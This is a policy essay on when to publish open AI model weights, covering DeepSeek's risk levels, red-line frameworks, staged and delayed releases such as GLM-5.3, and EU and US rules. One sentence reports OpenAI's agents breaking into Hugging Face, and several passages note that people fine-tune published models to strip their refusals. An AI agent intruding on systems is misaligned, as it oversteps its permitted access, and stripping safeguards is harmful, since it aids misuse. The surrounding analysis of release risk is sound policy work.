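Kapoor and colleagues used these steps to review earlier studies of seven kinds of misuse, including phishing, disinformation and biological weapons. Most studies skipped some of the steps, often the comparison with existing tools, so they could not show how much risk open models added. In their own analysis of two cases, the researchers judged the added risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low at the time, but thought open image generators had considerably increased the risk of fake sexual images of real people. The first judgement would be hard to defend now, because a marginal-risk estimate applies to particular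 models at a particular time and has to be redone when either changes.

The method also leaves open who bears the burden of proof. Good evidence for the fourth step is scarce, especially before release. A developer that treats missing evidence as a sign of low risk will nearly always publish, while one that treats it as a reason to wait will rarely publish anything near the frontier.

In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, reported on open-weight models at President Biden's request. It compared them with closed models and other existing technology, and found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence, and prepare to act if the risks grew. President Trump revoked the order behind the report in January 2025, but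 the agency's position was reasonable in 2024. Monitoring only open models, however, would reveal a dangerous one too late to stop its release. Monitoring closed models too would give some warning, because open ones usually catch up within months.

### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek wrote relative thresholds into its release rules in December 2026. On 3 December it posted a 12-page policy summary, which Cheng Qian (程茜, 2026) describes in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* as its first public account of how it classifies open models by risk. The policy's current status is unclear. The news site Guancha (观察者网) noticed the next day that the file was gone from DeepSeek's website, and its article, *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), relies on copies that social-media users had saved.

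DeepSeek's policy covers four risk areas: large-scale cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over AI. Manipulation includes deceiving large numbers of people and influencing a few powerful decision-makers. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), DeepSeek classifies a model separately in each area and, if the model is a candidate for open release, tests it without service-level safeguards.

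| Level | The model's ability in one risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Analysis against the red lines, measures to reduce the risk, and committee approval |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | As for L2, plus an internally documented safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line |

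Liu Xiaojie (刘晓洁, 2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that an internal ethics committee at DeepSeek must approve open releases from L2 upwards. At L2, DeepSeek also considers releasing the model in stages. Liu adds that the company distinguishes between a model that can deceive people and one that also tends to do so. This distinction is useful for a hosted service, but less so for open weights, because someone who wants a deceptive model can change a model's tendencies by fine-tuning it.

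An invented model shows how the levels work. Higher scores mean greater dangerous ability.

| Risk area | New model | Best open model | Best frontier model | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 72 | 61 | 70 | L3 |
| Chemical and biological weapons | 44 | 50 | 68 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 58 | 55 | 66 | L2 |
| Loss of control | 30 | 41 | 52 | L1 |

The new model's average is 51, slightly below the open models' 51.75. A rule based on averages would have let it through as L1, although it is better at hacking than any closed model. This is why each area is judged separately. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) likewise points out that a model can trail in general rankings and still have one worrying ability.

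DeepSeek could still offer this model through its website or API, because it assesses hosted services separately. To publish the weights, it would have to show a safety margin in hacking. Otherwise, it could delay the release, choose another version or limit the model's hacking ability, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. Suppose it removed some of the hacking data from training and the score fell from 72 to 65. The model would drop to L2, and the committee could approve it without the documented margin that L3 requires, even though it would still score four points higher on hacking than any published model.

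Something similar could happen with real models. Moonshot's data cuts lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on the company's hacking test from about five points above DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash to about five below. If V4.1-Flash was the strongest open model on that test, and DeepSeek's rules used no other test, the cuts would have moved K3.1 Pro from at least L2 to L1. It would then no longer have needed a red-line analysis for hacking, although it still solved four-fifths of the tasks.

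L1 could therefore become a serious loophole. Once any company has published a model that crosses a red line, a slightly weaker model counts as L1 in that area and needs only the ordinary assessment. DeepSeek's duties would also shrink whenever a competitor published a stronger model, which gives it a reason to let others release first. DeepSeek could close much of this loophole by applying the red lines at every level, though this would mean more work on models that turn out to be harmless.

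### Where the red lines come from

A red line marks an outcome that a developer treats as unacceptable even if many other models could also cause it. DeepSeek draws on version 2.0 of a framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, which has separate red lines for cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks, manipulation and loss of control. An earlier technical report, Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), also uses yellow lines as early warnings. When a model reaches a yellow line, its developer can test it more often or add safeguards before it becomes too dangerous to publish.

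DeepSeek acknowledges that its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and an emerging international discussion, according to *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Actualno. That is understandable, because nobody can run an experiment to find out how much help with a biological weapon is too much. But experts can disagree widely, so the choice of experts may matter as much as the test results.

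Concordia AI and Z.ai adapted the same red lines to open weights. Tse and colleagues recommend judging a release on four dimensions together:

- **Deployment environment** covers where people use the model and what oversight exists there. The developer of an open-weight model has to consider a hospital, a bank and a private machine with no oversight at all.
- **Threat source** means who or what could cause the harm, including malicious users, careless ones and flaws in the model itself.
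- **Enabling capability** is what the model makes possible without safeguards, especially any step that would otherwise stop an attacker. For an open model, that includes whatever fine-tuning could add.
- **Societal resilience** is how well people can prevent, withstand and recover from the harm, for instance by repairing software quickly or checking orders for synthetic DNA.

The first three dimensions determine how much danger a release creates, and the fourth determines how much of that danger society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when its release would create more danger than society can absorb. A hacking model might therefore be too dangerous to release now but acceptable in two years if software companies get much better at delivering security fixes.

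This makes the threshold more realistic but harder to apply. Open weights reach every country at once, and some countries repair their systems much more slowly than others. A developer that bases its decision on well-defended American companies may expose a hospital elsewhere that runs ten-year-old software. If the developer plans for the least prepared country instead, it may never publish a strong hacking model, even though open models can help defenders. Tse and colleagues do not give a formula for this choice.

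### Why open weights need a lower threshold

Suppose 200 people want to use a model for a particular attack, and a developer is willing to accept one expected success. If the developer offers the model only through a hosted service that stops 90% of them, 20 get through, so it can accept a model that gives each of them up to a 5% chance of success. If it publishes the weights, all 200 can use the model, and the acceptable chance falls to 0.5%. The developer should therefore withhold the weights of some models that it would be willing to host.

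Tse and colleagues add that skilled attackers can share altered copies with everyone else. They also cite evidence that the gap in dangerous ability between models with and without safeguards increases with model size. Scores measured with safeguards in place may therefore be particularly misleading for large models.

The lower threshold that Tse and colleagues recommend applies to the model's ability as released, before anyone has tampered with it. A developer that has removed the safeguards and trained the model for harm in its tests has measured part of the extra danger directly. It should still use a lower threshold than for a hosted model, because more people can misuse the weights, but it need not lower the threshold again for tampering it has tested, since that would count the same danger twice.

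The framework sorts releases into three zones. In the green zone, the risk stays broadly acceptable even if someone removes the safeguards or trains the model for harm, so the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with further measures by the developer and the hosting platforms, so the developer restricts access or releases the model in stages. In the red zone, the model has crossed a red line and the developer suspends the release. If new evidence puts a published model in the red zone, only others, such as hosting platforms and defenders, can reduce the harm.

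These zones do not match DeepSeek's levels. A model weaker than an existing open one would be L1 even if both belonged in the red zone. DeepSeek also tests every open candidate for loss of control, whereas Tse and colleagues leave it out of their list of risks that open release makes worse because they found no substantial evidence that open release worsens it. They would add it if such evidence appeared.

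### How other developers draw the line

OpenAI used both kinds of threshold for gpt-oss. The absolute threshold was its High level, and the relative threshold used existing open models as the baseline. The High level is a stricter limit for open weights than for ChatGPT, because OpenAI can offer a High model through its own service if it judges the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI's April 2025 framework also allowed it to adjust its requirements if another company released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Even a developer with a fixed baseline may therefore relax its rules in response to competitors.

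Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 based its risk thresholds on catastrophic outcomes, such as a large biological attack. Meta would stop developing a model that uniquely enabled one of these outcomes, and would not release a model that helped significantly without making the outcome possible. The word "uniquely" made the first test relative, because a model could avoid the top category if other tools already enabled the same outcome. Meta has since published an *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, now in its second version. Tse and colleagues cite it as an example of a developer acknowledging that the monitoring of open models remains underdeveloped.

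Thinking Machines compared Inkling mostly with existing open models, whereas Moonshot compared K3.1 Pro with the most advanced closed models. Guancha reports that Alibaba and Tencent have both said they will limit the hacking abilities of their advanced models. Limiting one ability can be more attractive than keeping a whole model closed, because most customers do not want that ability.

In its risk framework, xAI (2025) refers to quantitative thresholds that it "may utilize" to manage misuse and loss of control. Numerical thresholds are easier for outsiders to check than terms like "significant help" or a "sufficient margin", as long as the company publishes the test and the result. But "may" leaves xAI free to decide on some other basis. A precise number can also measure the wrong thing, particularly if it counts refusals.

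### When small steps add up

The cumulative increase that Wallace and colleagues warned about can be worse than the test scores suggest. Suppose the best open model scores 30 on a test of dangerous ability, and six developers in turn each add 5 points, an increase each considers marginal. All six models pass, and the best score rises to 60.

The later releases may add much more danger than the earlier ones. If an attacker must complete five stages to succeed, and the score is the percentage chance of completing each one, then the chance of success is the score raised to the fifth power.

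| Model | Score | Chance of completing the attack | Added by this release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30 | 0.2% | |
| First release | 35 | 0.5% | 0.3 points |
| Second release | 40 | 1.0% | 0.5 points |
| Third release | 45 | 1.8% | 0.8 points |
| Fourth release | 50 | 3.1% | 1.3 points |
| Fifth release | 55 | 5.0% | 1.9 points |
| Sixth release | 60 | 7.8% | 2.7 points |

The score has doubled, but the chance of completing the attack is 32 times as high. The sixth release adds nearly ten times as much danger as the first, though both raise the score by the same amount. Real attacks don't fit this calculation exactly, because an attacker may retry a failed stage or already know how to complete some stages. Still, a rule that allows a 5-point increase at any level of ability is probably too strict for weak models and too loose for strong ones.

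Developers could instead measure the increase from a fixed date. If they allowed a total increase of 15 points, the first three releases would pass and the fourth would not. The fourth developer could fairly complain that its model added no more to the score than each earlier one did. But nobody can withdraw the first three models, so some developer has to be the first to stop. An absolute limit of 50 would allow the fourth release and block the fifth.

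Each of these six models would be at least L2 under DeepSeek's policy, because each beats the best open model. DeepSeek would therefore have to compare every one with its red lines, which should reveal the cumulative danger if the red lines stay fixed. The L3 boundary offers less protection, because it rises as the best closed model improves. A model that scores 60 is L3 when the best closed model scores 58, but only L2 once a closed competitor reaches 65.

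Tse and colleagues want developers to review periodically whether the overall trend should change the threshold. Developers could lower it if defences have not kept up, or raise it if defences have improved. They should set the new threshold before the next model is ready, while they have less money and reputation at stake in the decision.

### When others have already published

Withholding a model can achieve little if people can already get an equivalent elsewhere. *Red Lines* (2026), a report on Chinese AI and American national security, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release strong open-weight models. If DeepSeek withheld a model, customers who need to keep data on their own machines could choose one from Alibaba or Moonshot, as Inc. Russia notes. DeepSeek would lose some of those customers, and attackers could make the same switch.

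This is a good reason to publish a model that is no more dangerous than existing ones. It does not apply to the first model with a new dangerous ability, because that model has no equivalent yet. A developer should also check that the existing model matches the new one in more than test scores, for instance in how much it costs to run.

Withholding a dangerous model achieves more when other developers withhold theirs too. If seven developers can each build the same dangerous model, and each independently has an 80% chance of withholding it, the chance that all seven do so is only about 21%. If each has a 95% chance, this rises to about 70%. Rules that look strict for one company can therefore fail for the group. But companies do not decide independently. DeepSeek's policy and the Z.ai framework both use red lines that Concordia AI helped write, so the two companies are more likely to withhold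 the same kind of model. A mistake in those red lines could also affect both.

### Who checks an internal safety margin

Suppose DeepSeek's red line corresponds to a score of 60 and its model scores 48 with the safeguards removed. The margin is 12 points before allowing for error, but only one point if the test could be wrong by 5 points and a better-funded attacker could add another 6. A company could describe either figure as its margin, and "sufficient" could mean anything above zero or something much larger. An outsider would need to know the red line, the test results and the allowance for error to judge whether the company had been careful.

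The policy requires DeepSeek to document this margin internally. Guancha reports that the committee overseeing the policy has at least seven members, drawn from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, with outside experts when necessary. A mixed committee may notice problems that the model's builders missed, but its regular members all work for the company that wants to publish the model. Liu doubts that companies will keep such self-imposed commitments when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

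For models that exceed the closed frontier, Tse and colleagues call for the most intensive testing before release, a third-party audit and continued monitoring afterwards. Models level with the frontier would get standardised tests and shared safety guidance, and those well below it would need only simple evaluations. DeepSeek's own L3 rule, by contrast, does not require an outside audit.

DeepSeek previously commissioned Concordia AI to assess its V4-Pro-0813 model independently, and Concordia published the result on 25 November, Cheng reports. A published assessment is better than a private one, but Concordia also helped write the framework behind DeepSeek's red lines. It is therefore better placed to judge whether DeepSeek applied those red lines correctly than whether they are set in the right place.

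Chinese developers in general rarely publish safety results. Actualno's article cites an October 2026 analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found published results for only 3.6% (about 31) of 857 models from nine leading companies. Many of the others may have been too weak to need detailed tests, but readers cannot distinguish those from models whose developers kept worrying results private.

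DeepSeek could publish the size of its margin and the reasoning behind it without revealing how to make a weapon. It could give the dangerous details to an independent evaluator before release.

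## Choosing the form of release

A model that is too dangerous to publish in full may still be safe enough to release in another form. Tse and colleagues think the question is often which form of release suits a model, rather than whether to release it. The table lists the main forms, from most closed to most open.

| Form | Control the developer keeps | What others lose | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
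| Withholding | Everything, unless someone steals the weights | Every use of the model, including defence | A rival publishes an equivalent |
| Hosted service only | Filters, monitoring, bans, repairs and withdrawal | Private use and study of the weights | Users get around the filters or open false accounts |
| Vetted access | As for a hosted service, plus the choice of users | Access for anyone the developer doesn't know or trust | The developer overlooks small defenders, or a partner misuses its access |
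| Gated download | The choice of who first receives the file | Access for applicants it turns down | One recipient shares the file |
| Smaller or reduced version | Full control of the strongest version only | The strongest abilities | The published version is still dangerous |
| Delayed weights | Full control until the release date | Time | Nobody uses the delay to prepare |
| Full weights | A licence, which is hard to enforce | Very little | People spread altered copies that nobody can recall |

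A developer can combine several of these forms, and can later choose a more open one.

### What the restricted forms cost

Even withholding a model does not make it perfectly safe. In their July letter, Microsoft (2026) and the other signatories point out that attackers can breach closed systems. A thief who copies the weights has the same access that a public release would have given, but defenders do not.

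An ordinary hosted service cannot satisfy customers who need to change the model, but a developer can serve some of them by letting them fine-tune it on the developer's servers. Thinking Machines sells such a service, called Tinker. Customers bring their own data and training methods, while the company holds the weights, watches for misuse and can close accounts. The company admits that fine-tuning allows more serious misuse than ordinary hosted access. It also claims that this arrangement keeps most of the benefits of openness. That seems overstated, since customers still have to send their data to another company and can lose access at any time.

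Vetted access suits a model that could help defenders but would be dangerous in general use. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview so they could find and repair flaws in their systems. Thinking Machines would also give vetted researchers access to a model's weights and internal workings. It notes that researchers needed open weights to discover how easily people can remove a model's refusals. Vetting might have slowed that work, because developers would have chosen who could look for faults in their models.

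A gated download gives more access, because approved users receive the file itself. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, its first major language model, to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan, and anyone could download them. Meta published the successor, Llama 2, openly that July.

The risk of a leak rises quickly with the number of recipients. If each one has an independent 0.5% chance of leaking the file, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with 20 recipients and over 99% with 1,000. A developer could put a hidden mark in each copy to identify the source of a leak, but Tse and colleagues note that people can defeat such marks with some effort. Encryption that lets a model run only with an authorised key might eventually give developers more control, though nobody has demonstrated it on a frontier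 model.

The best-known attempt to release smaller versions first was OpenAI's staged release of its language model GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI initially withheld the full model because it feared misuse (Axios, *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*, 2026). In February it published a version with less than a tenth of the parameters, followed by two intermediate sizes and, in November, the full model. OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse by then. But two researchers from Brown University had already published their own model of the same size in August, so withholding the full model after that probably achieved little.

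Staged release now usually means gradually widening access to a model, rather than publishing larger and larger versions. Thinking Machines suggests starting with hosted access for a limited group, then opening a monitored service to the public, and then perhaps publishing the weights. This approach depends on knowing what evidence should justify each step, which Thinking Machines says it has not yet worked out.

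### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. It said it would hold back the weights for two weeks of safety work because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said he knew of no Chinese developer that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

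Accounts of the stages differ. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.ai, say that vetted security partners tested the model before wider hosted access began. But My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that customers could use it from launch through Z.ai's coding products and API. Both may be right, since eWeek says that only the sensitive exploit features were restricted to partners. The public service would then have been a version without those features.

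According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai also published the weights of a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, while the larger one was still under evaluation. Flash has 320 billion parameters, less than half as many as the full model.

IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell’AI* reports that the full weights followed after about two weeks, as promised. Their licence requires some hosting companies with revenue above a set threshold to pass a Z.ai security review. Those companies are Z.ai's largest potential competitors in selling access to the model, so the clause may also serve a commercial purpose. It doesn't cover a small group that runs the model privately, and noze's *GLM-5.3* notes that compressed copies can already run on a laboratory's hardware.

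The delay benefited Z.ai commercially. While it held the weights, it was the only company that could sell access to the model, with subscriptions costing $18 to $168 a month. MindStudio calls charging for access before anyone can run a model for free a reasonable way to recover training costs. Dataconomy reports that Z.ai had also given paying subscribers GLM-5.2 before publishing its weights, so paid access came first even without the safety argument.

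Both motives were probably real. Z.ai gave up some sales by restricting exploit features to partners, which a purely commercial delay would not have required. Ding and Anderson also report that Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws before it published the weights. However, the model card, *GLM-5.3*, lists many capability scores but no results from the two-week safety evaluation. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what Z.ai tested or whether the results changed anything. The safeguards Z.ai added did not last, since Anthropic later removed most of the model's refusals.

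### Moonshot, Alibaba and OpenAI

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October and promised the weights by 4 November. Ding and Anderson mention the model later that month but don't say when the weights appeared, so whether Moonshot met its date is unconfirmed. It had met its date for Kimi K3 in July.

Both intervals were 11 days, which suggests a routine launch schedule rather than a delay based on how long safety work would take. Moonshot's main safety measure for K3.1 Pro was filtering hacking material out of the training data, and it had finished the filtering before the announcement. The interval still gave the company time to sell hosted access without competition, and it could have given outsiders time to test the model.

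On 16 November, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max as a hosted service only. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, contrasts this with the company's earlier flagships, but Alibaba had only recently released the weights of one. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* reports that it had kept the weights of its top models closed since late 2025. In August 2026 it published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, the first Max-tier model available for download. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that the published version handled only text, although the original could also interpret images.

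Alibaba said it would soon publish smaller versions of Qwen4, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. The newspaper mentions upgraded security measures and wider concern about open-weight models, but it does not report that Alibaba kept the flagship, Qwen4-Max, closed for safety. Keeping it closed makes commercial sense, since Alibaba claims the model beats Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at coding and plans a huge expansion of its data centres, which it can fill with paying customers. Other Chinese companies were limiting hacking abilities at the time, but that does not show that Alibaba made this decision out of caution.

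OpenAI's delay of gpt-oss has a clearer safety explanation. The company postponed the release in July 2025 to run more safety tests, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*. It published the weights on 5 August, after its worst-case tests. Hundreds of copies altered to remove refusals have appeared since, so the delay did more to inform OpenAI about the model than to make the model harder to tamper with.

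Commercial considerations may still have affected the timing. OpenAI launched GPT-5, a much stronger closed model, two days after gpt-oss, so the free model competed only briefly with the company's previous best. The safety reason may also have been true, since OpenAI published detailed results from its tests. Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI decided without outside oversight. They also report that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks, without comparable evaluations.

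### What makes developers open or close their models

Open weights help a developer's technology spread. Alibaba's Qwen models have 151,448 derivatives on Hugging Face, 2.6 times as many as Meta's models, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*. The people who make these derivatives have learned to work with Qwen and may later pay Alibaba for hosting. Releasing only smaller models openly can attract many of these users, which makes it easier for a developer to keep its flagship closed.

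Open weights also let other companies sell the same model. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, notes that competition among hosts pushes prices towards the cost of computing. Customers benefit, but the developer makes little profit from hosting to pay for training. A company trying to catch up may accept this to gain users, but one whose model already attracts paying customers has more to lose.

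Rivals can push a developer toward open or closed release. Z.ai's founder, Jie Tang, said that GLM-5.2 was partly a response to restrictions on American AI services, so a competitor's closure gave Z.ai a reason to open its model. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that closed developers can gain from restrictions on open ones. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warned that safety rules could entrench the largest companies. Forkast suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic were not among the first signatories of the July letter because they wanted to protect their closed businesses. That explanation fits OpenAI less well, because it signed later.

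Another worry is distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the answers of the developer's model. The Manhattan Institute says American developers keep even their older models closed partly because they fear this. A rival can already do it through an API, but the developer can limit its requests or close its account. A rival that has the weights can generate as many answers as its computing budget allows, without the developer noticing.

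Publishing weights wins a developer goodwill from researchers, but withholding them on safety grounds can also help its reputation, by making the company look responsible and its model look powerful. Critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity with its warnings about GPT-2. In August 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with hacking skills near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", and linked to GLM-5.3's launch page. His warning may well be right, but it also drew attention to the risks of a competitor's model a few weeks after OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face.

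Governments also influence these decisions. In *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough*, the Beijing municipal government advertised that anyone could download the model and use it commercially. By November, Chinese developers were responding to proposed export controls on hacking tools. Chinese companies therefore have official encouragement to publish models, but also a growing reason to limit what those models can do.

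### Antitrust protection in return for open releases

American developers are asking Congress for protection from antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors, so that they can work together against security threats and distillation. The Manhattan Institute proposes offering this protection as an incentive to companies that commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models pass independent risk evaluations.

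A predictable schedule would help businesses, which currently can't plan around occasional American releases. It could also help defenders, who would know when to expect models with new abilities. Legal protection could also help developers withhold dangerous models. Withholding a model achieves more when several developers do it, but an agreement between competitors to hold back products may violate antitrust law.

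The hardest part is finding models worth publishing. The institute says they must be strong enough to beat Chinese alternatives, safe enough to release and no threat to the developer's intellectual property. It believes such models exist but admits the range is narrow.

The window in which an open release is both competitive and low-risk may be narrow. Suppose the best Chinese open model is six months behind the American frontier. An American company that published its model three months after launch would be ahead of every open competitor, but it might also give attackers hacking abilities that no open model had before. If it waited nine months, the release would add little risk, but many customers would already have something better. A version with reduced hacking ability might avoid some of this conflict, because most businesses care more about coding and price than about hacking, but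 it would still have to pass the same tests.

The schedule could also put pressure on the evaluators. If a company lost its antitrust protection whenever a model failed, it would have a strong reason to lobby for a pass. But if it kept the protection regardless, a company that disliked open release could keep submitting models it expected to fail. A sensible compromise would be to let a company substitute a safer model by a set deadline, with an evaluator it does not choose or pay directly.

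Linking the two policies could also make everyone less secure. Sharing information about attacks benefits the public even when the companies involved publish nothing, and a developer that rejected the bargain might share less. Congress could avoid this by protecting basic information-sharing unconditionally and offering broader cooperation, such as joint action against distillation, in return for open releases. With that change, the proposal seems worth trying if independent evaluators can postpone any scheduled release.

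### What must happen during a delay

A short delay prevents little harm if nobody prepares for the release. In the earlier worked example, misuse caused 240 units of harm over two years. Even if withholding the weights stopped all misuse for two weeks, it would avoid fewer than 5 of those units. A delay can prevent more harm if defenders use it to make the model less useful to attackers, which for a hacking model mostly means repairing software.

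GLM-5.3 shows how much repair there may be to do. Z.ai and Chinese security teams used its models to find 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. My Big Plunge reports that only 53 had been made public at launch, with the rest under embargo while Z.ai notified the projects. Programmers would have had to repair about 170 flaws a day to fix the remaining 2,383 in two weeks, though some may already have been fixed without being made public. Google's security researchers normally give software makers 90 days to fix a flaw, so two weeks was very short for so many projects, some of which volunteers maintain.

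The pace of repair matters as much as the length of the delay. Suppose programmers normally repair 5% of the remaining flaws each week but could repair 15% if the developer sent them clear reports and suggested fixes.

| Length of delay | Flaws left at 5% a week | Flaws left at 15% a week |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 90% | 72% |
| 6 weeks | 74% | 38% |
| 12 weeks | 54% | 14% |

In this example, fewer flaws remain after six weeks with good help than after twelve weeks without it. The fixes also have to reach users. GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into attacks before people had installed them, so releasing the weights just after a wave of fixes could be particularly dangerous.

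A developer should therefore give defenders access before the public, starting with the people who maintain widely used software. Z.ai offered to scan open-source projects for bugs, which many of them could not afford to do themselves. It would also help to tell security teams what kinds of attack the model makes easier, so they can look for them. Thinking Machines warns that defenders need these stages to move quickly, because what they learn from one model can soon be out of date.

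Outside testers need enough time and access, including permission to fine-tune the model, to influence the release decision. The developer should publish the testers' main findings before it releases the weights. Monitoring the hosted service can reveal common forms of misuse, but it won't show what people might do without the service's filters.

The developer should also decide in advance which results would postpone the release. Z.ai and Moonshot announced an approximate or final date at launch, and a date is embarrassing to miss once it is public. OpenAI did not set a new date when it postponed gpt-oss in July 2025, so its testers could take longer to look for problems. A developer that wants to give customers some certainty could announce the earliest possible date and the conditions for meeting it, such as fixing the most serious flaws and completing an outside test.

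## What governments can require of developers

Z.ai decided for itself how long to hold back GLM-5.3, and OpenAI decided how long to test gpt-oss. As of early December 2026, neither the European Union nor the United States requires developers to get permission before publishing a model's weights. Developers' obligations depend on where they operate, how much computing power they used and sometimes how much money they make.

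| Rules | Open-weight models covered | Duty before release | Who checks | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | All, with fewer duties for open-source ones | Copyright policy and public summary of training data | The European Commission's AI Office | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; withdrawal from the market |
| EU, models with systemic risk | Presumed above 10²⁵ training calculations | Also risk assessment, adversarial testing and safeguards | AI Office | As above |
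| US federal testing framework | None | None | Nobody | None |
| California | Above 10²⁶ training calculations | Transparency report; large developers also publish a safety framework | State attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, from January 2027 | Much as in California | Published safety framework | A new state office and the attorney general | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
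| China, draft export controls | The largest and highest-ranked models, and some attack tools | Licence, with automatic approval for open source; no approval for banned tools | Commerce Ministry | Fines, confiscation of proceeds or prosecution |

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Offering a model as a free download can count as placing it on the market, so Moonshot probably came under the Act when it put Kimi K3 on Hugging Face.

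Open-source developers can skip most of the technical documentation if their licence lets anyone use, change and share the model, and they publish the weights and basic information about its design and use. The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, has the same exemption. Other signatories must keep their documentation for ten years and normally have 14 days to answer questions from companies that build on their models.

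The exemption depends on the licence as well as on publishing the weights. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission excluded licences that restrict who may use a model or at what scale. GLM-5.3's licence, which requires some large hosting companies to pass a security review, would probably not qualify.

The exemption also ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has taken more than 10²⁵ calculations. By the usual rule of thumb, K3 would reach that threshold after training on about 16 trillion tokens of text, counting only the 104 billion parameters active at each step. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI estimates that put the largest Chinese training runs at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, above the Act's threshold.

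A developer whose model crosses the training-compute threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, but can argue that the model is less dangerous than presumed. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. It may need to, because gpt-oss-120b, the open model with the most thorough published worst-case test, probably used too little compute to be presumed risky. OpenAI reported 2.1 million chip-hours of training for it, or very roughly 3 × 10²⁴ calculations.

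Developers of systemic-risk models have to test them adversarially, reduce the risks, protect the weights from theft and report serious incidents. Under the Code, they also define in advance what risk they will accept, use that to decide whether to go ahead, and send the AI Office a report before they place the model on the market. They don't have to wait for a reply, so a developer could publish the weights the same day it sends the report. The AI Office could then do much less about any mistakes it found.

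The Code also sets a relative threshold, under which signatories need not protect a model from theft if it is less capable than one whose weights are already public. This is reasonable, since a thief would gain little. Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, and no Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories. Developers that have not signed must still obey the Act, but they have to show the Commission that they comply in some other way.

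### What a recall can do to a downloaded file

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint experts to do so, order a developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines. It can also restrict a model's sale or distribution, or order the developer to withdraw or recall it. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

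If the Commission ordered Moonshot to withdraw K3, the company could take down its download page and stop selling access in Europe. European banks and hospitals would probably look for another model, because their lawyers would not want to defend the use of K3. But existing copies would keep working, and people without a copy could look for one on a site outside Europe.

The power to restrict market access therefore influences developers mainly before release, through the threat of losing access or being fined. A fine of 3% would cost Alibaba about $4 billion. A small laboratory would face a maximum fine of €15 million, which could ruin it if it had European assets but might be impossible to collect if it had none.

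### The United States government

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary programme for developers to give the government access to their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that an earlier version allowed 90 days. The final order rules out using the programme to create a mandatory licence for new models.

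Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to decide which models are powerful enough to be covered. According to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*, David Sacks wrote that officials meant to cover only big jumps in hacking ability, such as Mythos, not every new model version. Developers who take part let the agencies see a model before other outside partners do, and the agencies help choose those partners.

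A month of testing would be especially useful for an open-weight model because it is the last chance to act on the results. But on 4 August, officials told leading AI companies that the programme would not cover open-weight models, according to people quoted in The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said the administration wanted to support American open-source AI and that a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours. His second point is an argument against regulating any model, so it doesn't explain why open ones should be exempt from voluntary tests.

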